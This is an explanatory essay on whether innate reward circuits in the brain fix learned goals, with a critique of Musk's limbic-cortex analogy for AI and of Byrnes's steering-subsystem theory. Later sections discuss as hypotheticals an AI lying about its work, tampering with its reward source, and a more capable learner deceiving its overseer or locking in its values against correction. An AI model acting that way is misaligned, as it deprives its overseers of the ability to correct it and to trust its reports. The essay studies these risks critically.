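# Does Subcortical Reward Fix the Goals the Cortex Learns?

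## What drives, rewards and learned values are in the brain

Hunger, thirst, pain and the wish for company come mainly from circuits in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two regions beneath the cortex. Innate needs and dispositions like these are called drives. The same circuits help to produce reward signals, which register how good or bad the latest event was and change connections elsewhere in the brain. The cortex, the folded outer sheet that people use to perceive, remember and plan, learns partly under the influence of these signals. Researchers disagree about whether the signals fix the goals that a person or an animal ends up with or only shape them. Researchers who train AI systems with artificial rewards face the same question about those systems.

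A woman whose friend offers her an opioid at a party may refuse it even though she believes it would feel better than anything else she will do that month. Other drives, such as fear of illness or of contempt from people she likes, may outweigh the expected pleasure, in which case reward still governs her choice. Or she may have formed a goal, such as staying in charge of her own life, that she would keep even if it brought her less reward than the drug. Her refusal alone does not show which explanation is right. It also matters that she has never taken the drug, because whatever in her brain learns from reward has had no chance to learn from the drug's effects.

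### Fitness, reward and goals

Arguments about this question often fail to distinguish evolutionary fitness, the drives and rewards that evolution produced, and the goals that an individual learns. Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, and nothing in the animal needs to measure it. Drives and reward signals are features of the animal itself, and they exist because ancestors with them tended to leave more descendants. During its lifetime, the animal also learns values and goals. A learned value is an estimate, drawn from experience, of how good a situation, action or thought is. A learned goal is an outcome that the animal represents and plans towards.

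A small simulation shows how far apart these can lie even when everything works well. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function for a learning agent as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over candidate reward functions r.

Here h is the whole life history of an agent with reward function r in some environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments such agents might face. The researchers put agents on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

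They then tried 3,240 reward functions, with agent lifetimes of 75,000 time steps. The best one gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in hungry agents, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. The size of the penalty also mattered, as some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents drank plenty but ate too little.

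Fitness depended only on freedom from hunger, while the reward function also covered thirst. The learned values covered the particular corners where food and water were, which no inherited reward function could specify because the corners changed from one environment to the next. Singh and colleagues also point out that reward always arises inside the animal, as the brain's response to an object in the world such as food.

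In that experiment the researchers computed fitness and selected the fittest. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which, as in nature, selection happens only through births and deaths. Its agents inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations, learn during their lives, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age.

Contraception is the standard example of a mismatch in people. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the theory that the brain is a fitness maximiser, citing people who use contraception, adopt unrelated children or take vows of celibacy. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* raises the puzzle of why evolution produced separate reinforcers for food and sex. An animal born with the concept of genetic fitness, and a desire for it, could have done without them and would never have invented condoms.

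The example shows only a gap between fitness and drives. A couple who use a condom still get what the sex drive rewards. The drive never rewarded the number of surviving grandchildren, so the couple have not departed from their reward, and a learner that cared only about reward might do the same. Adoption is similar if the drive to care for children responds to any small child in the house. Celibacy comes closer to the disputed case because it means forgoing a strong reward, though the approval of a religious community may also be a reward. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an online essay on how human values arose, likewise distinguishes between the step from evolution to human values and the step from the human reward system to human values. Only the second step bears on whether reward fixes goals.

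### The anatomy, and two misleading names

The hypothalamus, at the base of the forebrain, monitors the state of the body and contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs many reflexes that don't require learning. Some neurons in its uppermost part, the midbrain, release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a large role in reward learning. These neurons send dense projections to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The cortex depends on older structures to produce behaviour. According to *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), it influences behaviour through projections to motor centres below it rather than controlling it directly.

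Popular writing often places the drives in the "limbic system". *The limbic system* (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007) traces the term to the French anatomist Paul Broca, who in 1878 applied the word "limbic", from the Latin for border, to a curved rim of cortex. In 1937 James Papez proposed that a circuit through the hypothalamus, thalamus, cingulate gyrus and hippocampus underlies emotion, and in 1952 Paul MacLean coined "limbic system". *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) says that it has been hard to define the system by function or even to list its contents. The paper's own list of principal parts includes the amygdala, septum, hippocampus and olfactory cortex but not the hypothalamus, and it classes the cingulate cortex, which Broca and Papez both included, with the neocortex.

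A claim that the cortex serves the limbic system is ambiguous, because the limbic system includes both circuits that generate hunger and the hippocampus, which stores memories and is itself partly cortex. The grouping may still reflect a real anatomical pattern. Across 182 mammal species, Imam and colleagues found that a larger olfactory system than brain size would predict tends to go with a smaller neocortex (a correlation of −0.63) and a larger hippocampus (0.46). They trace the pattern to two styles of wiring, but these do not correspond to innate drives and learned goals.

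MacLean also proposed the "triune brain", in which early mammals added an emotional layer to a reptilian core and later mammals added a reasoning layer. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, reject both this evolutionary history and the division of labour between layers. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, and emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the amygdala. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* reports that neurobiologists abandoned the model long ago, though psychology textbooks still teach it. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* provides good evidence against the model by describing a three-layered cortex in the lamprey, a jawless fish, with about the same share of inhibitory neurons (22%) as in mammals.

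*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* describes a hierarchy in which evolution elaborated existing circuits and added new ones, while many ancient circuits stayed essential. To ask whether subcortical reward fixes the goals the cortex learns, we need only assume that some circuits have mostly innate responses and that others learn from them, regardless of which evolved first.

"Subcortical" is also a poor synonym for "innate". The striatum, amygdala and cerebellum all lie below the cortex and learn throughout life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, therefore divides the brain by whether a part learns rather than by how deep it lies.

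### How a cue comes to predict food

The standard account of this learning borrows an equation from computer science:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's previous situation, s′ is its current one, and r is the reward it received in passing from s to s′. V(s) is the learned value of s, meaning the total reward the animal expects from then on, with delayed reward reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The temporal-difference error δ, a form of reward prediction error, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the current situation, minus the value of the previous one. After each step the learner adds a fraction α of this error to its old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

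Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and is followed by food with a reward value of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let the value of waiting for a tone stay at about zero, since tones are rare.

| Trial | V(tone) at the start | δ when the tone sounds | δ when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

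On the first trial, the tone has no learned value and the food is a surprise. That surprise raises the tone's value, so on the second trial the tone produces a positive error and the food produces a smaller one than before. Eventually the whole error occurs at the tone. If the experimenter then withholds the food, δ at the time the food was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

Dopamine neurons behave much like δ. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* reports that they fire strongly at an unexpected reward, and that with training this response moves back to the cue that predicts the reward. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review of the monkey recordings, stresses a related rule from the study of animal learning, that learning requires the reward to be unexpected as well as close in time to the cue. Researchers still argue over what else dopamine signals, because Sadacca, Jones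 and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found responses in rats to cues whose value the animals could only have inferred.

The preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) shows which parts of this loop learn. Mice smelled an odour, and on three trials in four the researchers then used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The task involved no food or water. Over training, dopamine release began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation was omitted. These effects were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Striatal neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor responded more and more to the odour but not to the dopamine itself, which is how a stored value V should behave.

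The team then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had not learned this. Dopamine neurons responded to changes in the stimulation roughly as the equation requires, with a burst at the start and a dip at the end. So the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit, while the values it uses come from experience, and both are subcortical. In mice working for real water, silencing the same part of the striatum with a drug made dopamine neurons respond more to water that a cue had already signaled, as expected if that region supplies the prediction.

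### Actor, critic and world-model

Engineers have separate names for the jobs in such a learning system. The critic estimates value, which is V in the equation. The actor chooses actions, and a positive δ makes it more likely to repeat the action it just chose. A world-model predicts the results of an action, which lets the system plan.

When a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, its critic gives a high value to standing by the lever, its actor has a strong tendency to press, and its world-model represents that pressing brings a pellet. If the rat then eats its fill, the critic's value and the actor's tendency still reflect what it learned while hungry, and they will need new experience to change. Only the world-model lets the rat work out straight away that pressing is no longer worth the effort. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017) explain in *Learning, Reward, and Decision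 Making* that a value learned from prediction errors sums up past reinforcement but doesn't record what the reward was or how much the animal wanted it at the time.

A learned value therefore contains less information than a learned goal. The number in the critic doesn't represent the pellet. To have the pellet as its goal, the rat must represent it, which requires something like a world-model. Two animals could receive identical rewards and store similar values while planning towards different outcomes.

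These jobs map only roughly onto brain regions. Most researchers place the critic in the striatum, though *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* suggests the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and O'Doherty and colleagues also list value signals in the amygdala and several other cortical areas. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, warn that "reinforcement learning" means a family of problems and algorithms in machine learning, a kind of learning in psychology, and a network of brain regions in neuroscience. They add that the link between dopamine and prediction errors varies considerably with the details of the experiment, and that people also learn from reward using working memory and episodic memory, which the simple equation leaves out.

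### Four meanings of "fix"

The claim that reward fixes a person's goals can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Reward may be the origin of a goal, but we can't infer from that origin what the person values now. For example, a boy starts practising the piano because his mother praises him, and forty years later he plays alone because he loves the music.

Reward may instead be the content of a goal, meaning that the person wants the reward itself. Somebody who takes a pill purely for the feeling it gives has roughly this sort of goal. A father who wants his daughter to recover from an illness does not appear to, because he would turn down a pill that only made him feel as if she had recovered. His concern could come entirely from an innate drive to care for children and still have his daughter as its content.

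Reward has continuing control over what someone wants if the wanting changes when the reward does. For example, a man who goes off oysters after eating a bad one would stop ordering them. Habits are a familiar exception. O'Doherty and colleagues note that habits can persist when their outcomes are no longer beneficial, so a habit can originate in reward without remaining under its control.

In the last sense, the reward function determines from the outset where learning is heading, whatever the learner wants along the way. Singh and colleagues gave their agents Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Mathematicians have proved that these estimates converge on the best possible policy for the given reward function if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. People don't live long enough to do this,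 and they leave most things untried. The woman at the party has never taken the opioid, but a learner that met the conditions of the proof would have taken it many times.

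## The argument that the cortex serves the limbic system and an AI layer would serve both

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, argues that the drives stay in charge of the cortex even though the cortex is much more intelligent. He has suggested that a powerful AI could keep serving people in the same way. He has made this argument loosely, mostly in interviews, but it depends on a serious claim about what reward does to a learner.

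### How Musk's claim developed

Musk described the layers in February 2017 at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Newsweek quotes him as listing a "primal brain", then the cortex, then a "digital self" made up of a person's applications, emails and photographs. In ScienceAlert's wording, the lowest layer is the limbic system. He thought merging with AI might solve "the control problem", which is how to keep people in command of machines more intelligent than they are. Fortune (2017) reports that he saw the merger as mostly a matter of bandwidth, the speed of the connection between a brain and its digital counterpart.

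On *The Joe Rogan Experience* on September 7, 2018, he said that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and spends most of its computing power on making it happy, though people may think their reasoning is in charge (transcript by The Singju Post). He thought an AI could become a third layer if its link to the cortex carried so much information that the AI "doesn't de facto separate". If billions of people had such a layer, he said, the future would be "the sum of human will". This was his best case, and earlier in the conversation he had said of advanced AI that "we will not control it".

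The fullest later version of the argument is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024. Fridman asks what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, and Musk suggests that humans could be a "source of will". His main example is that people put enormous thought into obtaining sex, mostly without wanting children, and that dating apps now add a great deal of digital computing. In a benign future, he says, AI might likewise be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

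Fridman objected that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that the wish for power is probably limbic too and that some people do want to relieve suffering. He then acknowledged that there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals", such as his own wish to understand the universe. He didn't explain how those goals serve the limbic system.

In 2026 Musk relied on the argument less. In a February interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, and hoped that an AI trying to understand the universe would keep people around because they are more interesting than rocks. In July, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he called the belief in such control an illusion and compared the future relation between people and AI to that between chimpanzees and people. He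 had long warned that humanity was the "biological bootloader" for AI, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he recast this warning as a possible form of success.

### The argument in five steps

Musk never set the argument out formally, but it can run as follows:

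1. The cortex is more capable than the circuits that produce the drives.
2. The cortex still works mostly to satisfy the drives.
3. It does so because the drives supply its reward.
4. An AI layer would stand in the same relation to the brain as the cortex does to the drives.
5. So the AI's aims would track ours.

He doesn't state the third step explicitly, but he comes close when he attributes sex without procreation to the release of dopamine. He also says that "even reptiles have" the limbic elements, which echoes the discredited triune brain theory. The argument works equally well, though, if "limbic system" means the mostly innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

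The hypothalamus can't plan a week ahead, and the cortex, which can, still spends much of its time on finding food, warmth and company. This is a counterexample to the common fear that a more intelligent system will end up ruling a less intelligent one, as humans came to rule chimpanzees. Musk's own remarks in 2026 assume that it will. But chimpanzees never supplied the reward that trained human brains. If reward explains the difference, then the source of an AI's reward matters much more than the gap in intelligence.

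Intelligence also doesn't provide a reason to do anything. A planner that could predict the result of every action would still need some way to rank the results. Evidence from brain damage supports this. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that combines emotional signals with planning. Their logical reasoning was intact and they knew the relevant facts, but they made disastrous decisions in their own lives. Such a patient might list the merits of two jobs accurately but have no feeling for which merits matter more. Damasio proposed that people normally rely on "somatic markers", bodily feelings that past experience has attached to particular options, and that these patients lack them.

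The patients are good evidence that people decide badly when they reason without emotional signals, but weaker evidence that the drives are in charge. The damaged region is part of the cortex, and damage there leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem intact, so a patient can still get hungry. He seems to have lost the connection between such signals and the options in front of him. Much of that connection has to be learned from experience, because no innate drive can identify a particular business partner as untrustworthy. The cortex evidently needs some way to evaluate its options, but that way of evaluating could start from innate reward and later favour things that innate reward doesn't.

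### Does the cortex only serve?

Some of Musk's own remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that the limbic system is in charge. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he agrees that people can control their "limbic instinct for violence" better than chimpanzees can. *Limbic–cortex model*, a page on the fan site Muskwiki, records an example in which engineers keep unnecessary parts in a design because they remember the pain of once removing a part they turned out to need. Musk recommends removing parts anyway, and calls this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct".

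A defender can answer that one drive is overruling another. The man who doesn't throw the punch is afraid of prison, and the engineer who removes the part wants her colleagues to admire a lighter rocket. Both explanations are plausible, but if every act of restraint counts as service to some other drive, no behaviour could count against the claim that the cortex serves the limbic system, and it would no longer be an empirical claim about the brain. (Whether every learned goal begins in an innate drive is a separate dispute.) To test the claim, we would have to change a drive or a reward and see whether the person's goals change with it.

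"In service to" also blurs the different meanings of "fix". Taken literally, it means that the cortex's goal is to make the limbic system happy, but a woman planning her friend's birthday dinner is thinking about the friend and the food. Musk might mean only that her goals originated in the drives. That would be little comfort about AI, because a machine could acquire its goals from human reward and then pursue them even if people later came to want something else. For the AI to stay on our side, the reward would need to keep controlling it, or its learning would need to lead reliably to the goals the reward favors.

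### From the cortex to an AI layer

Musk proposes a faster connection between people and AI. In 2024 he calculated that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average, because nobody produces 86,400 words or symbols in a day, which would be one per second. He said that for an AI that could exchange terabits per second, a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". A faster link would let people tell an AI more about what they want.

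However, the drives influence the cortex through learning, not speed. The prediction error δ is only a single number at each moment, but it has a large influence because it changes the learner's connections. A fast link that carried only requests and answers would not change the AI's goals unless somebody also used it for training.

The comparison with the cortex therefore depends on what signal would train the AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk said he expects the reinforcement learning of the future to be "RL against reality", in which an AI designs a piece of technology and the laws of physics determine whether it works. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk answered that people already fool one another all the time, and that he hopes engineers will build tools to trace a deceptive thought to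 its source inside the system. Even if those tools work, physical tests would reward the AI for designing a rocket engine that runs, whether or not anyone wanted it. On this forecast the AI's reward would not come from the brain, so the comparison fails.

Social media come closer to what the argument requires. Musk told Rogan that these systems succeed according to how much "limbic resonance" they achieve with their users. If a company trains an AI to maximise this, a student who means to revise for an exam may watch videos until two in the morning, because the system has served her drives at the expense of her goal. Futurism reports a post in which Musk predicts that AI will "one-shot the human limbic system", slang for overwhelming it at once.

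The last step of the argument, that the AI's aims would track ours, is therefore ambiguous, because "our aims" could mean either the limbic system's aims or our learned goals. An AI that aimed only at a father's limbic state might give him the pill that makes him feel as if his sick daughter had recovered, even though he would refuse it. If the aims that matter are people's learned goals, an AI could serve their limbic systems perfectly and still fail to do what they want.

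Another difficulty is who controls the reward signal. A company that trains an AI chooses what to reward, whereas nobody outside an adult's brain chooses what the hypothalamus will reward. Musk sees the danger, and said in Axios' *Elon Musk* that Neuralink's long-term aim was to prevent governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence. An implant would give many people access to an AI, but that access would not in itself give them authority over its training. In the post about the limbic system, Musk also predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, and added that "we're gonna program it that way". Under that plan, the programmers' wishes decide the outcome, whatever the users' drives favour. Even a well-meaning company could not just add up "the sum of human will", because people want incompatible things and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give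 each wish.

The signal would also have to keep operating. Hunger comes back every day for as long as a person lives, but a developer can stop training an AI and release it with its connections fixed. The AI then keeps whatever goals it has learned without further reward. A very capable AI might also interfere with the source of its reward. People do this too when they take drugs, but they can't redesign their own hypothalamus. In Dubai, Musk observed that a person's "digital ghost" lives on in emails and social media after death. Old emails are harmless, but an AI with plans of its own would keep pursuing them after the drives it was supposed to serve had gone.

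### A layer that answers to human feeling

An essay published online in 2026 uses a similar picture to propose an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay describes humans as limbic systems that drive cortices, and today's AI as cortex-like processing that has learned what emotions look like but has no source of them. It argues that obedience is too weak a standard, because a powerful enough cortex could follow the letter of its instructions and defeat their purpose. It instead proposes "structural accountability", in which human values shape an AI's processing from the start, as emotional signals in the brain influence which plans a person considers in the first place.

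The model for a better interface is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere that helps detect conflicts between motives and plans. A chat window only passes messages back and forth, but this interface would keep a lasting record of the user's values and compare the AI's output with it.

The author also argues that present methods bolt values on after the fact, and compares the resulting failures to those of Damasio's patients. The comparison is strained because training on human feedback changes the same network that holds the rest of an AI's knowledge, so "bolted on" describes the timing of the training better than the structure. The proposed interface has a harder problem, since something has to learn the user's values correctly before it can check anything against them. A reader replied that such a scheme would probably just move the alignment problem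 into the part of the system that holds the desires.

The same reader pointed out that evolution put the cortex and the drives in one body, where neither could live without the other, whereas a superintelligent AI might be able to run a civilisation without humans. This is a strong objection to the comparison, and it also suggests a different explanation of why the cortex serves the drives. Animals whose cortex neglected hunger tended to die before they had young, so over many generations selection adjusted the drives and the learning system to each other. People and AI have no such shared history. Even sharing a body does not guarantee that an individual's cortex will serve the drives, since a hunger striker may starve to death for a political cause, even though this kills the cortex as well as the hypothalamus.

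Engineers might remove some of these differences by training an AI continuously on signals from its owner's brain, giving her sole control over those signals, and building it to shut down when she dies. The argument would then depend entirely on the assumption behind its third step, that whoever supplies a learner's reward determines its goals. The cortex is Musk's only example of this. If the cortex learns from the drives and then comes to want things for their own sake, an AI that learned from its owner's reward could do the same.

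## The view that every learned goal originates in an innate drive

Steven Byrnes has a theory of how the drives could supply the cortex with its goals, as Musk assumes they do. He holds that every human motivation, from thirst to a love of justice, ultimately comes from what he calls the steering subsystem, the mostly innate part of the brain, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it produces more or less random output early in life and becomes useful only through learning.

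### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

The theory starts from a problem about wiring. A genome can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue or, in a mouse, to a dark shape growing larger overhead. It can't connect a circuit to the neurons that represent debt, because each brain recruits different neurons for that idea as it learns. Yet people find debt unpleasant. Byrnes proposes a loop that gets round the problem:

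1. The cortex forms a thought. Byrnes uses the word broadly, so that a memory, a plan and a decision to stand up all count.
2. Learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, score the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, and each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps or for tears. One of them predicts valence, meaning how good or bad the thought is overall.
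3. The steering subsystem combines the scores with its own information about hunger, pain and so on. It then produces the actual valence, along with any hormones or reflexes that the situation calls for.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger and can move muscles or call up further thoughts. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and forms another.

Suppose a woman tries a kind of cake she has never eaten. Signals from her tongue reach both her cortex and her brainstem, where innate circuits respond to the taste with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive valence. Her predictors had forecast a milder response, and the error changes them so that the idea of eating this cake now has a high valence. When she idly thinks of the cake a week later, the thought has a slightly positive valence. A workable plan to buy the cake has a higher one, and walking into the bakery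 has a higher one still, because she has learned that each of these tends to lead to the next. Her thoughts therefore move towards getting the cake. She has learned a goal whose content is the cake, which no innate circuit represents.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *social agency* doubts that this kind of behaviour involves planning from a learned model of the world. On its account, Byrnes has just learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it. That could explain a phone call to a bakery, but it less naturally explains another plan Byrnes jokes about, dropping hints about the cake in his essays before his birthday. If the objection is right, Byrnes learned from other people how to get food, but hunger and taste could still explain why he wants it.

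### When the steering subsystem overrides the learned estimate

For most thoughts, the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own about whether anything good is happening. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (updated in 2024), Byrnes proposes that the subsystem then works in "defer-to-predictor mode", passing on the learned estimate unchanged as the actual valence. In "override mode", innate circuits replace the estimate with a value of their own.

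His example is a man who feels cold downstairs and thinks of a cosy sweater in his bedroom. The walk takes thirty seconds and nothing pleasant happens on the way, so only the learned estimate keeps him going. When he pulls the sweater on, innate circuits for warmth and touch override the estimate, and the predictor learns from that override. It can learn about the idea "I'm going to put on my sweater" in one step, because he has had the idea in mind the whole time.

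In symbols, let V(s) be the learned estimate of valence at one moment, V(s′) the estimate a fraction of a second later, and g the value that the innate circuits supply in an override. The predictor learns from the error T − V(s), where

T = V(s′) in defer-to-predictor mode, and T = g in override mode.

The standard equation has r + γV(s′) in place of T, so V predicts the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes's V predicts only the next override, whenever it comes. He prefers this version partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He doubts the choice matters much to the larger theory and expects real brains to blend the two modes.

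The choice affects whether the drives keep control after a goal is learned. If reward stops altogether, a standard learner that keeps learning with γ below 1 will gradually lower all its values to zero. In Byrnes's version, the absence of an override carries no information, so a learned value can persist for years without any reward. His innate circuits have some time limits, though. In his simplest illustration, they stop the production of digestive enzymes if the predictor has been triggering it for a long time and no food has arrived. How firmly the drives control a distant goal, such as a seat in parliament, would depend on whether similar limits apply to it.

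Byrnes finds such a limit in a story told by the psychotherapist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns feared heights, and his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. It suddenly did after about fifteen minutes, and he went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes thinks the predictors kept triggering fear until an innate circuit shut the reaction down because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained them. He admits this is speculation piled on speculation. He had only worked through the circuit in his head, without simulating it, and he describes the anatomical evidence for it as less than solid.

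Innate circuits can also override the valence estimate in response to another predictor's score. Byrnes explains an experiment on salt-deprived rats this way. When neither kind of override occurs, he accepts that the information used to select one thought over another comes almost entirely from the learned predictors, even though it passes through the steering subsystem.

### Why Byrnes thinks nothing else could supply a desire

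Byrnes argues that our reasons for caring about something must eventually end in something that just feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. A woman on hunger strike, for instance, could be asked why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, to use Byrnes's example. Whatever reason she gives, we can ask why she cares about that.

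He supports this with the case of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by building its own model of them. Byrnes says that if its reward were always zero, it would produce random moves forever and never start to fight for justice. This is good evidence about where goals originate in programs of that design. But MuZero's designers gave it nothing except reward to learn its preferences from, so the case doesn't show whether the brain has another source. It also doesn't show whether reward keeps controlling goals after they are learned. If somebody trained MuZero to win at chess, ended the training and only then set the reward to zero, it would play as well as before.

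Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, which says that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. He argues that without the steering subsystem, the cortex could only learn to predict its sensory inputs, which is knowledge of what is. He acknowledges that some people reject the law. Even if it is true, it limits the conclusions a person can validly draw, but the dispute here is about what causes desires. For example, a head injury can change what a person wants without giving them any premises to reason from.

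The biological evidence comes mostly from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects the same of people. In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports the theory with work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company. These findings count against the common assumption that the drives are all selfish and that kindness must come from the cortex. They don't explain how a wish for company could develop into a commitment to free elections. Byrnes acknowledges such gaps, saying for example that nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind his occasional desire to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

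### The hunger striker

On Byrnes's account, the hunger striker's desires for food and for freedom both come from innate drives, and they compete much as hunger competes with sleepiness. But while she may announce the strike in public so that giving up would shame her, or ask her friends to keep food out of the room, hunger never leads her to plan as cleverly to break the strike. If simple innate circuits lie behind both desires, she should show foresight in pursuing both.

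Byrnes's explanation is that planning to limit her own future choices requires her to think about herself, and people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. Those thoughts trigger social drives such as pride. Social drives therefore influence her whenever she makes plans about herself, while hunger mostly affects her thoughts about food. He has rewritten this explanation several times, most recently in June 2026.

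Pride explains why a woman persists in a fast better than it explains her choice of cause. It would support a fast for freedom or one for religious purity, depending on which the people around her admire. The drive may be the same in both cases, while the content of the goal comes from those people.

The explanation can be tested, because it implies that people with weak social drives should rarely make sacrifices of this sort, however well they understand the cause. Byrnes says that high-functioning sociopaths fit this, since they can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being moved by either. He bases this partly on knowing a couple of them. If he is right, people need social drives to acquire a concern for justice, but they might keep it after those drives weaken.

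### A cortex that plans to change its own drives

Many people would describe the striker as a reasoning self fighting primitive urges, and Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who writes about the brain, makes a similar distinction between the cortex and the older structures. Byrnes replies that "me" and "my urges" are both concepts in her learned model of herself and don't correspond to parts of her brain. He also denies that either subsystem is an agent, because the cortex can't sustain a thought that gets a negative valence, and the steering subsystem has no picture of the future and so no goals for it. He compares them to two interlocking gears in one machine.

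A person can therefore decide to alter the circuits that produce her drives. If the thought of doing so scores well, the steering subsystem will give it a positive valence, because it has no understanding of how the plan would change it. Byrnes imagines surgery, but a milder method already exists. Doctors have begun to treat addiction with drugs that act on the receptor for the hormone GLP-1, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reports that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry this receptor. A man who asks for such a drug because his drinking frightens his children is using one drive, his care for them, to weaken another. His drives still control him afterwards, though the drug has changed them slightly.

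In a comment on Byrnes's early essay *Inner alignment in the brain*, a reader objected that a much more capable cortex could deceive the subcortex or block further changes to its own goals. Byrnes agreed completely, and wrote that without careful design such a system would at some point lock in whatever values it then had. He recognised a trace of this in himself. He is delighted when a new food changes what he likes, but he would hesitate to read nihilistic philosophers if they might stop him caring about the future. Someone who avoids a book for that reason is protecting a learned goal from later learning. The drives' continuing control over people may therefore depend partly on people having few ways to escape it.

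### Marblestone's songbirds and the count of cell types

Marblestone describes the steering subsystem as a teacher that evolution built into the same brain as the learner. He puts more weight than Byrnes on how complicated the teaching signals can be, and his best example is birdsong. A young songbird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song than expected, so the reward signal depends on something the bird has learned. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone also cites fruit flies as evidence that one brain can train many separate predictors, since they have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron serving different compartments of a learning centre. He says the theory is far from validated in its details.

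*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint from February 2026, looks for the two subsystems in the brain's cell types. It takes the number of molecularly distinct types in each region from a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, and the number of neurons in each region from a second atlas. It then relates them by a power law:

number of cell types ∝ Nᵝ

N is the number of neurons, and β measures how quickly new cell types appear as regions get larger. A region with four times as many neurons would have twice as many types if β were 0.5, and eight times as many if it were 1.5. The paper's text gives no values for β but reports that it is below 1 for the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus, and above 1 for the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, a structure next to the striatum. Learning regions seem to grow by repeating similar units, and steering regions by adding new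 kinds of cell.

We would expect this pattern if the genome stores many specific rules in the steering subsystem, but many of those rules have little to do with reward. The preprint's example is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to time the contractions of dozens of muscles and coordinate them with breathing. We can't tell from a count of cell types how many of them help to compute reward, or whether an animal's goals stay tied to reward once it has learned them.

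The preprint is also not independent support for Byrnes, since it credits him with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and with help during the writing. It has not been peer reviewed. Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse atlas for the same point, so the two accounts rest on much the same kind of data. The preprint also notes that puberty, body fat and social dominance can all change the strength of innate drives, so even the steering subsystem is not entirely fixed at birth.

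### Does an innate starting point determine where learning ends?

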